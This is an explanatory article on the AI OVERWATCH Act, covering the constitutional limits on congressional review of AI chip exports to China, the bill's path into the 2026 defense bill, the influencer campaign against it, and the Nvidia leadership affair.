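Some opponents of the AI OVERWATCH Act say it would take away powers that the Constitution gives the president. On January 15, 2026, a conservative account called Wall Street Mav wrote on X that the bill would undermine Trump's authority as commander in chief and limit his ability to restrict chip exports. The second claim is wrong, because the bill limits approvals, and the president could still have every license refused. White House adviser David Sacks reposted the message with the comment "Correct," according to Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (2026), though he may have been endorsing only the general point about presidential authority.

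### Who has power over exports

Article II of the Constitution makes the president commander in chief, and presidents conduct negotiations with other governments. The commander-in-chief power gives Sacks little support, because a sale by Nvidia to ByteDance is not a military operation. The diplomatic argument is stronger, since Trump's chip policy came out of talks with China, and a law that limits what he can offer Xi Jinping gives him less to bargain with.

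But Article I gives Congress the power to "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations," and exports are foreign commerce. Khawam points out that presidents control exports under laws that Congress wrote, including four general statutes since 1949 on civilian goods with military uses. The third lapsed in 2001, and the fourth, the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), came 17 years later. In between, presidents kept the controls in force under an emergency-powers statute rather than the Constitution alone.

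Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang objected to the bill on practical grounds, saying that "one source in the government to enforce laws I think is plenty." He added that export control had been assigned to the Commerce Department for good reason. Congress made that assignment, however, and has the power to change it.

In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), the Supreme Court upheld President Roosevelt's ban on selling arms to Bolivia, which a company had violated by selling machine guns there. Roosevelt had acted under a resolution that Congress passed for the purpose, so Congress can give a president broad power over exports. Defenders of presidential power often cite the opinion, which calls the president the "sole organ" of the nation in foreign relations, but the case does not show that he can ignore a limit Congress has set.

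### Why one chamber or committee cannot veto a license

No version of the bill gives Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, a veto over chip sales, though several other accounts warned that the bill would. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) rules out such a veto.

Jagdish Rai Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and in 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation. The law at the time let either chamber of Congress cancel a suspension. The House voted to cancel Chadha's in 1975, without action by the Senate or the president, and he challenged the vote in court.

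The Court reasoned that the House had changed Chadha's legal rights, which only legislation can do. Legislation requires "passage by a majority of both Houses and presentment to the President," according to the opinion quoted in Ballotpedia's *Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) v. Chadha*. The House had acted alone, so its veto was unconstitutional.

An export license also creates a legal right, since it lets Nvidia ship chips it otherwise could not. A vote to take that right away would have to pass both chambers and go to the president. Congress therefore cannot give a veto to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, to either chamber, or to both chambers acting without the president. A joint resolution is allowed because it becomes law in the ordinary way, with both chambers passing it and the president able to sign or veto it. The notice and waiting period in S. 4456, the Senate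 bill, are also allowed. In *Chadha* the Court distinguished the legislative veto from laws that only require officials to report a decision and wait, which give Congress time to legislate.

This solution made it much harder for Congress to block arms sales. The Arms Export Control Act (AECA) originally let the two chambers block a sale by majority vote, without the president's approval. Congress switched to joint resolutions in early 1986 because of *Chadha*, so a president who vetoes a resolution now needs only 34 senators to save the sale. Later that year, both chambers voted to block a missile sale to Saudi Arabia, which would have been enough to stop the sale under the old procedure.

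Khawam notes that no court has struck down the AECA's joint-resolution procedure. This is weak evidence that the procedure is constitutional, because no resolution has ever become law, so nobody has had one to challenge. The better argument is that Congress can pass a law about foreign commerce at any time.

*Chadha* also limits how far Congress could strengthen the bill. If Congress made a committee chairman's "hold" on a license legally binding, that would be a one-person veto. A court could strike down that clause and keep the rest of the law, as the Supreme Court did in *Chadha*. BIS, the Commerce Department's licensing bureau, could then approve the sale even if the committee objected.

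### A license issued in defiance of the bill

If the bill became law and Trump still ordered BIS to license Blackwell chips for China, any court that heard the case would start from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that he had no power to do so.

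Justice Robert Jackson wrote a separate opinion that courts have since treated as the standard test. He sorted presidential actions by their relation to what Congress has done:

- A president who acts with Congress's authorization has the most power, because he can use Congress's powers as well as his own.
- When Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, the president may share power with it, and the outcome depends on the circumstances.
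- A president who acts against the will of Congress has the least power. He can rely only on his own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress has over the subject.

Applied to chip licenses, the test gives these results:

| License for China | Relation to Congress | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| H200, under current law | Authorized | ECRA lets BIS grant it |
| H200, after certification and the waiting period | Authorized | The bill allows it |
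| H200, after the president vetoes a resolution against it | Authorized | A vetoed resolution is not law |
| H200, without certification or before the wait ends | Forbidden | The bill requires both |
| Blackwell B200 | Forbidden | The bill requires BIS to refuse it |

Jackson wrote that courts can uphold a president who defies Congress "only by disabling the Congress from acting upon the subject." To uphold the B200 license, a court would have to decide that Congress has no power to ban chip exports to China, which is very unlikely given Congress's express power over foreign commerce.

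The president's best precedent is *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015). A 2002 law let Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" recorded as their birthplace on their passports. Presidents George W. Bush and Obama both refused to apply it, and the Supreme Court sided with the executive branch. The Court held that only the president can recognize foreign governments and their territory, and that the law contradicted his position on Jerusalem. The president has no such exclusive power over chip sales. In the same opinion, the Court rejected a broader claim that the president controls foreign relations generally.

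Nvidia would also have to decide whether to use an unlawful license. If the license was void, shipping the chips could violate ECRA. Nvidia could answer criminal charges by arguing that it had relied on BIS, but civil fines, which can reach twice the value of a sale, do not require proof of intent. The government has five years to seek them, so a sale in 2027 could still lead to a fine in 2032, under another president. Nvidia's lawyers might therefore stop a B200 sale before a court blocked it.

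### Earlier limits that Congress wrote into law

Congress has overruled presidents on exports before, and the closest precedent is the defense bill for fiscal 1999. President Clinton had moved the licensing of commercial satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department in 1996. American satellite makers then came under investigation for helping Chinese engineers study failed rocket launches, because the advice could also have improved Chinese missiles. Congress responded in the 1999 bill by classifying the satellites as "defense articles" and returning their licensing to the State Department.

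That law reversed a president's loosening of controls on technology for China, as the AI OVERWATCH Act would, and Congress passed it as part of a bill he needed. It gave decisions on satellite exports to a stricter department, which still answered to the president, but did not ban the exports.

The same law required the president to certify to Congress, at least 15 days before any export of missile equipment or technology to China, that the export would not measurably improve Chinese missiles or space rockets. Presidents have since sent many of these certifications, usually as short letters that name the item and repeat the words of the statute. Certifications for H200 sales might take the same form if Congress did not insist on the supporting analysis.

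Section 40 of the AECA, which prohibits arms exports to state sponsors of terrorism, is the better precedent for an outright ban. It is also less strict than the ban on Blackwell chips, because the president can waive it and the secretary of state decides which countries it covers. S. 4456 itself names China and has no waiver.

The lack of a waiver makes the bill less flexible but probably not unconstitutional. If Congress can prohibit an export, it does not have to let the president make exceptions. Presidents can also use waivers to undo most of a ban. After the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, Congress suspended satellite exports to China unless the president found them to be in the national interest, and Presidents George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton repeatedly made that finding.

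The satellite law also shows how long a statutory control can last. Congress did not let the president move most satellites back to Commerce until January 2013, more than 14 years later, even though American manufacturers had complained for years that they were losing sales to European competitors.

### Whether a court would hear the case

Someone with a good legal argument against a license may be unable to get a court to consider it. People who think a federal agency has acted unreasonably normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, but ECRA exempts everything BIS does under one part of ECRA from that act's judicial review provisions. The Senate bill, S. 4456, would put its new rules in the same part and has no review clause of its own, so the exemption would cover the certifications, the waiting period and the ban.

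Courts have left limited room for legal challenges. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), a federal appeals court said that, despite a similar exemption in the previous export law, judges could still hear constitutional claims and claims that officials had exceeded the authority Congress gave them. But in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court stressed that claims of exceeded authority rarely succeed. The agency must have done something that a statute specifically prohibits, and a mistaken or poorly reasoned decision is not enough.

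A license for B200s would meet that standard because the bill says BIS "shall deny all licenses" for restricted chips. An H200 license that BIS issued on day 10 would also meet it. A poorly reasoned certification would not, because BIS would have taken the step the bill requires.

Someone must also have standing to sue, which means a concrete injury that the license caused and a court could remedy. Chadha's injury was obvious because he faced deportation. The parties most affected by a chip license are the seller and the buyer, and both want the sale.

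Individual members of Congress would probably fail if they sued to enforce the bill. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled that six members could not sue over a new law that they said had weakened their votes. The House or the Senate as a whole might have a better chance if BIS withheld a certification that the bill required, but the law on such suits is unsettled, and a majority of the chamber would have to support suing.

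Private companies would have other difficulties in suing. An American cloud company waiting for H200s would have to show that the Chinese sale delayed its own chips. An American AI developer could argue that the license strengthens a Chinese competitor, and courts sometimes accept increased competition as an injury. But that developer probably also buys chips from Nvidia and may not want to sue over its supplier's sales.

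Any plaintiff would first have to know about the license, which is confidential under ECRA. A court can stop a shipment that has not left but has little control over chips already in a Chinese data center. Mast's June amendment in the House would allow a resolution to name the buyer, which could alert a company in time to sue.

### Certifying and reporting as little as possible

An administration that disliked the bill could most easily get around it by signing every certification, however weak the evidence. S. 4456 requires BIS to attach its analysis but sets no standard of proof, and a judge would be unlikely to review the quality of that analysis. Arguing that a bad certification is unconstitutional would not help challengers either, because the Supreme Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that an official who exceeds statutory authority does not automatically violate the Constitution.

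Officials would have to be more careful about facts than about forecasts. Under a general criminal law, knowingly making a false statement in a document that a statute requires the executive branch to send to Congress is punishable by up to five years in prison. A forecast that a sale will not harm national security is hard to prove false. But BIS would also have to certify that the government has "no information indicating" that the buyer supports China's military or intelligence services. If an official had read evidence of such support in a report, the certification could be a crime. The Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute, so the risk might become real only under a later president, and a pardon could remove it.

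The administration could also submit a short "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy," the plan that Commerce must send to Congress before licensing can resume. S. 4456 requires a strategy that "details" six subjects, but it sets no minimum length and does not let Congress reject the document. Committee members could argue that five vague pages do not meet the requirement and that the freeze on licenses continues, but BIS could disagree and resume licensing.

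A court would probably leave that dispute to Congress. In *Guerrero v. Clinton* (1998), a federal appeals court declined to judge the adequacy of reports that the executive branch owed Congress, reasoning that Congress could do so itself. The situation would be different if the strategy never arrived, because BIS would then be licensing chips during a period when the bill orders it to refuse them.

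Congress can respond to poor paperwork without going to court. It can hold hearings, demand documents, delay nominations or forbid BIS to spend money on processing licenses for China. The site that published Faisal's report on the defense bill also reported that senators had voted to subpoena Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he skips a December 17 hearing on Nvidia chips in China. A subpoena can make an official explain a license but cannot cancel it. Congress can stop licenses with a spending ban once the ban becomes law.

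### Signing statements and emergency powers

Trump could sign the defense bill and say in a signing statement that he will apply the chip provisions only as far as they are consistent with his powers over foreign affairs. The statement would not change the law or bind a court, but he could use it to tell BIS to treat the ban as advice.

Bush issued a signing statement about the Jerusalem passport law, and the executive branch won in court 13 years later because the Constitution supported its position. Clinton objected to the satellite transfer in his signing statement on the 1999 defense bill, but his administration carried it out on schedule. For chips, a signing statement would matter mainly as a warning that BIS might not comply.

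The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 looks more promising at first. It lets the president regulate or prohibit many transactions, including exports, once he declares a national emergency over a foreign threat. The law also mentions licenses. Trump could claim that an emergency requires Blackwell sales to China and authorize them under IEEPA.

A claim that IEEPA lets the president allow chip exports banned by the AI OVERWATCH Act would be weak. A license under IEEPA normally permits something that the president has restricted under IEEPA, and nothing in IEEPA lets him suspend a ban in another statute. The AI OVERWATCH Act would also be newer and more specific than IEEPA, and it leaves out the emergency exception found in the AECA. The Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, so it would be unlikely to read an unstated power to lift export bans into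 the law. A challenger would still need standing to sue. Trump could much more easily use IEEPA to tighten controls on chips.

### What the bill leaves to the president

S. 4456 does not cover the rental of chips abroad, so BIS could let Chinese companies use Blackwell chips over the internet. BIS could withdraw its November 2026 rule on such rentals without asking Congress, and a court would have no statutory ban to enforce.

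Other proposals for the defense bill could change this. Representative Mike Lawler's House amendment would add a definition of "remote access" to ECRA, covering a foreign person's deliberate, reckless or negligent access over a network to items under American jurisdiction. That would put BIS on firmer legal ground if it wanted to require licenses for rentals, but it would not oblige BIS to refuse them. To bind a reluctant administration, the final text would have to forbid specified kinds of remote access, as S. 4456 forbids exports of restricted chips. The July version that Senator Jim Banks's office summarized is weaker because it relies on a certification by Commerce.

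The president could also have BIS refuse all licenses for China, including those for H200s. The bill would not require BIS to approve a sale, even one that met every condition. Nvidia has no right to a license, and ECRA's exemption would keep most complaints about a refusal out of court. Congress would have to pass another law to force the sales.

This leaves Trump some of the bargaining power that Sacks wants to protect. He could still threaten to cut China off and carry out the threat the same day. But he could promise H200s only subject to the certifications and a waiting period, and he could not promise Blackwell chips without going to Congress first.

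### The case against having Congress judge single sales

Even people who accept that Congress has power over exports can doubt that it should review individual licenses. Khawam quotes the Congressional Research Service's explanation that Congress delegated some of this power to the executive branch, and he considers its officials better suited to detailed, urgent decisions. BIS can consult engineers, intelligence agencies and the company, and change a license's conditions as it learns more. Congress can only vote yes or no on a resolution, usually with less information and within a month.

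Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result in *Chadha* but would have decided the case on narrower grounds, because the House had judged whether particular people met a legal standard without giving them the protections of a court. A company whose purchase Congress blocked would have no hearing either. The comparison is imperfect, since nobody has a right to buy American chips, and courts have upheld laws that singled out the Russian software company Kaspersky and the Chinese company Huawei. But if Congress names buyers one at a time, it may treat similar companies differently for political reasons.

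The economist Peter St Onge, a critic of the bill, warned that in Congress "lobbyists make the rules." Lobbyists also have access to the executive branch. According to Model Republic, Huang met with Trump about export controls in December 2025, the month Trump approved the H200 sales.

The critics' diplomatic argument is stronger. Once members have publicly denounced a sale, the administration can no longer drop it without appearing to give in. Khawam therefore prefers private consultation followed by formal review, even for Blackwell chips, so that officials could quietly withdraw a sale that Congress was likely to oppose. He concedes that this would work only if the administration accepted congressional oversight as legitimate.

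These objections apply much less to the ban. A limit of 21,000 in total processing performance (TPP) is a general rule, and Congress can debate it in advance without knowing about any particular buyer. Congress may choose the wrong number, but legislatures set numerical limits all the time. The ban would also be the easiest provision for a court to enforce, because a judge would only have to compare a chip's specifications with the statute.

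## How the bill reached the annual defense bill

Representative Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025 as a purely Republican bill, with 15 Republican co-sponsors by its first vote. It drew little attention until mid-January 2026, when the Trump administration issued its rule for H200 sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which Mast chairs, approved the bill the following week. Its supporters then spent most of the year looking for a way to get it through both chambers, and settled on the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA).

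### The January hearings

The administration released the H200 rule on January 13, a day before Mast's committee held a hearing on AI competition with China. Former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger told the committee that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernization, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Oren Cass, chief economist of the conservative think tank American Compass, said business executives had apparently reshaped American policy for short-term profit. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Trump of using export controls as "a bargaining chip in tariff negotiations with China."

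Mast presented his bill as an extension of the committee's existing work. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026), he said that he reviews sales of fighter jets, their engines and the missiles on their wings, and that Congress should also review chips that could help a foreign military. He conceded that not every chip sale is a military sale.

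The same day, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, defended the H200 policy before the House Science Committee. He called the H200 a "suboptimal chip" and promised that Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips would not be available to China. When asked about military uses such as nuclear weapons design, he said China already had chips that could do such work.

Kratsios's promise later made it easier for Republicans to support a ban on Blackwell sales, because they could say they were writing the president's policy into law. It did not help them stop H200 sales, which the president had approved.

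### The online campaign

On January 15, about a dozen conservative accounts on X began attacking the bill. Laura Loomer, an activist with 1.8 million followers, called it "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight" and wrote "Kill the bill," Axios (2026) reported. That evening White House adviser David Sacks endorsed one of the posts. Mast replied that his job "is not to be a yes-man to David Sacks" or to Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang.

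Some of the posts said Democrats were behind the bill, though it had no Democratic sponsors. Loomer warned that if Democrats won the House, Hakeem Jeffries could "greenlight" chip sales to China, but no version of the bill lets Congress approve a license.

Model Republic, a publication of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, compared the posts and concluded that someone had probably coordinated them. Two accounts used the words "Democrats and their Deep State partners," and one of them and a third account misspelled "AI" with a lowercase L in place of the capital I. Other similarities are easier to explain. Seven accounts used some form of the phrase "strip Trump of his" power, and four invoked his authority as commander in chief, but such phrases are common enough in conservative politics that different people could have chosen them independently.

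Two accounts misspelled the bill's name in the same way, which suggests copying, but one posted about three hours after the other and could have copied the name from it. The broader pattern is better evidence that the accounts shared talking points, but it does not show who wrote them or whether anyone paid for the posts.

Model Republic's main suspect was Influenceable, a firm that pays conservative influencers to post. In 2025 a journalist reported that the firm had offered $1,000 or more for each post attacking a plan to stop food-stamp recipients from buying soda. Several accounts in the January campaign had promoted films or politicians that Influenceable also promoted, and two had disclosed paid partnerships for one of the films.

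Johnston reports in *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign* that The Midas Project later found that one participant, Gentry Gevers, had been a recruiter for Influenceable. Johnston calls this "still not a smoking gun," because influencers who work with one firm often work with others and sometimes join campaigns without pay. Loomer has denied taking money for her posts.

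Nvidia had publicly opposed the bill and clearly stood to benefit from others' opposition to it, but the Daily Caller News Foundation found no direct evidence of a paid campaign. Nvidia did not respond to its questions. Mast and Republican Representative Bill Huizenga nevertheless alleged payment without producing a record of it. Mast wrote to Huang on X about "your paid minions," and Huizenga told the committee that people were "literally being paid" to hold these opinions.

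The public may never learn whether the influencers' posts had a sponsor. Johnston notes that American law requires a television advertisement against a bill to identify its sponsor, but that no equivalent norm exists for such posts.

### The 42 to 2 vote

The committee voted on January 21, six days after the posts began. Another Republican, Warren Davidson, attacked the campaign at the meeting, saying that influencers had spread lies "at the behest of foreign governments and corporate lobbyists." The posts seem to have won over few members and may have annoyed some.

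Supporters of the bill lobbied too. According to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation gave Republican members a fact sheet answering the main objections. Microsoft had also endorsed the bill. Unlike Nvidia, Microsoft buys many chips and could benefit from the bill's exemption for trusted American companies that place chips abroad.

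As part of an agreement with Democrats, Mast replaced his original text before the vote with one that banned the most powerful chips. Meeks would have preferred to ban the H200 as well. He voted for the bill because it would stop Blackwell sales for at least two years and delay H200 sales, Roll Call reported.

Two Republicans, Andy Barr of Kentucky and Rich McCormick of Georgia, voted no. Neither explained his vote at the meeting, but McCormick had given a likely reason a week earlier. He told the House Science Committee that he was glad China could buy the H200 because the sales were good "for business, for Nvidia, for America" and would keep American technology the standard.

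Barr's reasons are less clear. Responsible Statecraft's *Bipartisan outrage after Trump greenlights Nvidia chips to China* reports that he called the AI race "the defining competition of the century" at the January 14 hearing, a view that people on either side of the H200 dispute could hold.

Darrell Issa, a California Republican, voted present, which counts neither for nor against. He said that "Congress is not a good regulator" and worried that the review would delay chip production. He proposed moving the review from the end of the licensing process to the beginning.

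Issa's idea would also have given Congress more time to investigate buyers, but the committees would probably have needed a second, shorter notice once the departments settled the final conditions.

Despite the lopsided vote, committee members disagreed about the H200 itself. Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, offered an amendment stating that selling the chip to China endangers national security. It would have had no legal effect, but Republicans, who were willing to give Congress a say over Trump's policy, rejected it in a party-line vote. Mast had advised Trump against the sales, but said the amendment would "disregard" the security conditions in the bill.

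The bill still needed time on the House floor. Majority Leader Steve Scalise, who controls the schedule, had not taken a position on it when the committee voted.

### From the Senate bill to the defense package

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Senate bill, S. 4456, on April 30. *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) lists five co-sponsors: Republicans Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts, and Democrats Elizabeth Warren, Catherine Cortez Masto and Jeanne Shaheen.

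The sponsors gave different reasons for the same text. Banks said it would "bolster President Trump's national security strategy." Warren, one of Trump's most persistent critics, argued that China copies the technology it buys from American companies and then drives them out of business. Banks needed support from Republicans who did not want to oppose the president, and Warren needed it from Democrats who did, so both arguments were useful.

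In the House, Mast filed his bill on June 27 as a proposed amendment to the defense bill. Filing did not guarantee a vote, because the House Rules Committee chooses which amendments reach the floor. An amendment considered alone gets up to ten minutes of debate and a group gets up to 40, according to *H.R. 8800*, the House Republican Cloakroom's floor guide to the defense bill. The House passed its defense bill on July 22 by 219 to 206, with six Democrats in favor and seven Republicans against, according to MeriTalk.

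The Senate version matters most for the final bill. In mid-July, senators put the AI OVERWATCH Act and two related bills into the manager's amendment, a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill offer together. The final bill's reported ban of at least 18 months matches that package and not Mast's amendment, whose ban had no end date.

Senator Jim Banks announced, a little prematurely, that he had secured the act's place in the Senate defense bill. A news report that his office reposted said only that the measures "may end up" there. On July 14, Democrats had voted against starting debate on the defense bill because they opposed its cost and the war with Iran, so the Senate could not yet adopt the package.

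The Senate had apparently still not passed a defense bill three months later. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the bill that the full House had passed with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. In years when the Senate does not pass its own bill, senior members of the two armed services committees can negotiate a common text and bring it directly to both chambers.

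That procedure allowed the chip bills to get into the final text without a separate vote in either chamber, but it also allowed negotiators to remove them. In 2025 negotiators removed the GAIN AI Act, Banks's earlier chip measure, even though the Senate had passed it. In July 2026 the AI OVERWATCH Act had less formal support than the GAIN AI Act had received, but its backers still had several months to win over the leaders who would decide.

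### The companion bills

The July package contained two bills besides the AI OVERWATCH Act, and lawmakers have pressed a third one on a related subject:

- The Chip Security Act would make companies do more to track their chips abroad and prevent smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on March 26, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).
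- The MATCH Act would push American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The same committee approved it on April 22, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) quotes Mast as saying that China cannot make its own advanced chips without those tools.
- The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to people who use controlled chips over a network without possessing them.

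Together the bills would cover licensed sales, smuggled chips, rented chips and chipmaking machines. If they covered only licensed sales, a Chinese company that could not buy an H200 might turn to one of the other sources.

The Chinese government denounced the July package as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It probably has more to fear from the MATCH Act than from the AI OVERWATCH Act, because China's chip industry depends on foreign equipment, whereas Beijing was itself keeping most H200s out of the country.

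### Opposition from industry and the White House

Nvidia, its competitor AMD and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act. Huang publicly argued that the Commerce Department should remain the only agency in charge of export controls. Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told Axios that critics of the H200 policy were unintentionally helping foreign competitors, and that American companies should be free to compete for "vetted and approved commercial business."

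Rizzo's argument assumes that the Commerce Department's vetting is good enough, which the bill's supporters deny. A chipmaker also has a practical reason to oppose congressional review. A month's wait with an uncertain result makes it harder to promise a delivery date, and Nvidia has to order chips from its manufacturer long before it ships them. Issa raised a similar concern about production.

As the final negotiations approached, some opponents criticized the decision to use the defense bill to pass the chip bills. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, urged Congress in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) to leave out measures that could harm the AI chip industry. A defense bill without additions would be simpler to pass, but the chip bills would then almost certainly expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to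 start again.

The White House has sent mixed signals on the bill. Sacks opposed it in January, and an unnamed White House ally told Axios that Mast was acting like "Huawei's Employee of the Month." But Mast said the administration had given him technical help with the committee version, including a change that lets the executive branch add countries. In January, Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026) predicted that the vote would cause a rift with the administration. Six months later, when the bills entered the Senate package, the administration still had not publicly stated its views on them.

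The Trump administration may have preferred to stay silent. The ban on Blackwell chips matched what Kratsios had promised, so openly opposing the bill would have suggested that Trump wanted to sell them. Supporting it would have meant accepting a check on his deals with China.

### Huang's resignation and the December hearing

In November, news reports described a relationship between Huang and a businesswoman suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that she is a Chinese asset, and Beijing also rejects the suspicion. Huang resigned in mid-November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23. NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026) reported that the board cited input from the U.S. government in concluding that his return posed no national security risk.

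Although the affair did not show that Nvidia had broken export rules, it made lawmakers less willing to trust the company's statements. That mattered to the bill because the H200 policy relies heavily on Nvidia's certifications about its sales and buyers. Trump also claimed credit for Huang's return, which gave lawmakers a new reason to ask how independently his administration would judge Nvidia's license applications.

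On November 19, Mast published licensing records showing the kind of approvals that the bill would have let Congress see in advance.

Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. He apologized for falling short of Nvidia's standards of conduct, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said he supported export controls and that Nvidia had complied with them. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company. Huang could support controls in general and still oppose this bill, since he objected in January to giving Congress a role in enforcing them.

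At the same hearing, Huang said he had changed his mind about smuggling. That helps the case for the Chip Security Act more than the case for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which deals with sales that companies report to the government and so would miss smugglers, who do not apply for licenses.

The same day, the Banking Committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, signaled for the first time that he supported adding the chip bills to the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. Scott's committee handles export controls in the Senate, and congressional leaders normally want the chairman of the responsible committee to agree before they add its bills to the defense bill. House and Senate leaders had already accepted the measures, Faisal reported, so Scott's approval was the last one needed.

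The scandal may have made it politically harder for Scott to hold out, but the timing doesn't prove that it caused his decision. Senators had put the bills into their package four months before Huang resigned, so the scandal cannot explain how the bills reached him. Politico published its report before noon on the day of the hearing, so Scott had probably decided before he heard most of the testimony.

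At a defense conference in California that weekend, Banks said the hearing "made the case about why we have to pass that legislation now," according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). He also cited a Ronald Reagan Institute poll, saying that over 60 percent of Americans opposed sending China the highest-end chips.

Banks seems to have mixed up two of the poll's questions. When the institute asked whether the government should strictly limit sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, 57 percent said yes and 36 percent said no. The 64 percent figure came from a question about whether chip trade policy should put preventing a Chinese military advantage ahead of letting American companies sell abroad. Both results favor Banks's position, but neither question mentioned a role for Congress.

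### What still has to happen

Congressional leaders had not released the final defense bill by December 4, though they expected to do so within days. Both chambers must then pass it in the same form. Until they do, leaders can still change the text.

Final defense bills usually attract more support than the House's party-line vote in July would suggest. The 2025 bill passed the House 312 to 112 and the Senate 77 to 20, more than two-thirds in each chamber.

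Trump would have to veto the entire defense bill to stop the chip provisions. He vetoed one in December 2020 over legal protections for internet companies and the renaming of military bases, among other issues. Congress overrode him on January 1, 2021, the only override of his first term.

Congress has about as little time in 2026. If it sent Trump the bill on Monday, December 21, his ten days to sign or veto it, not counting Sundays, would run through January 1, 2027. That would leave both chambers less than two days to override a veto before the current Congress ends at noon on January 3. If Congress sent the bill later, Trump could wait until it was too late for an override, and the new Congress would have to pass the defense bill again.
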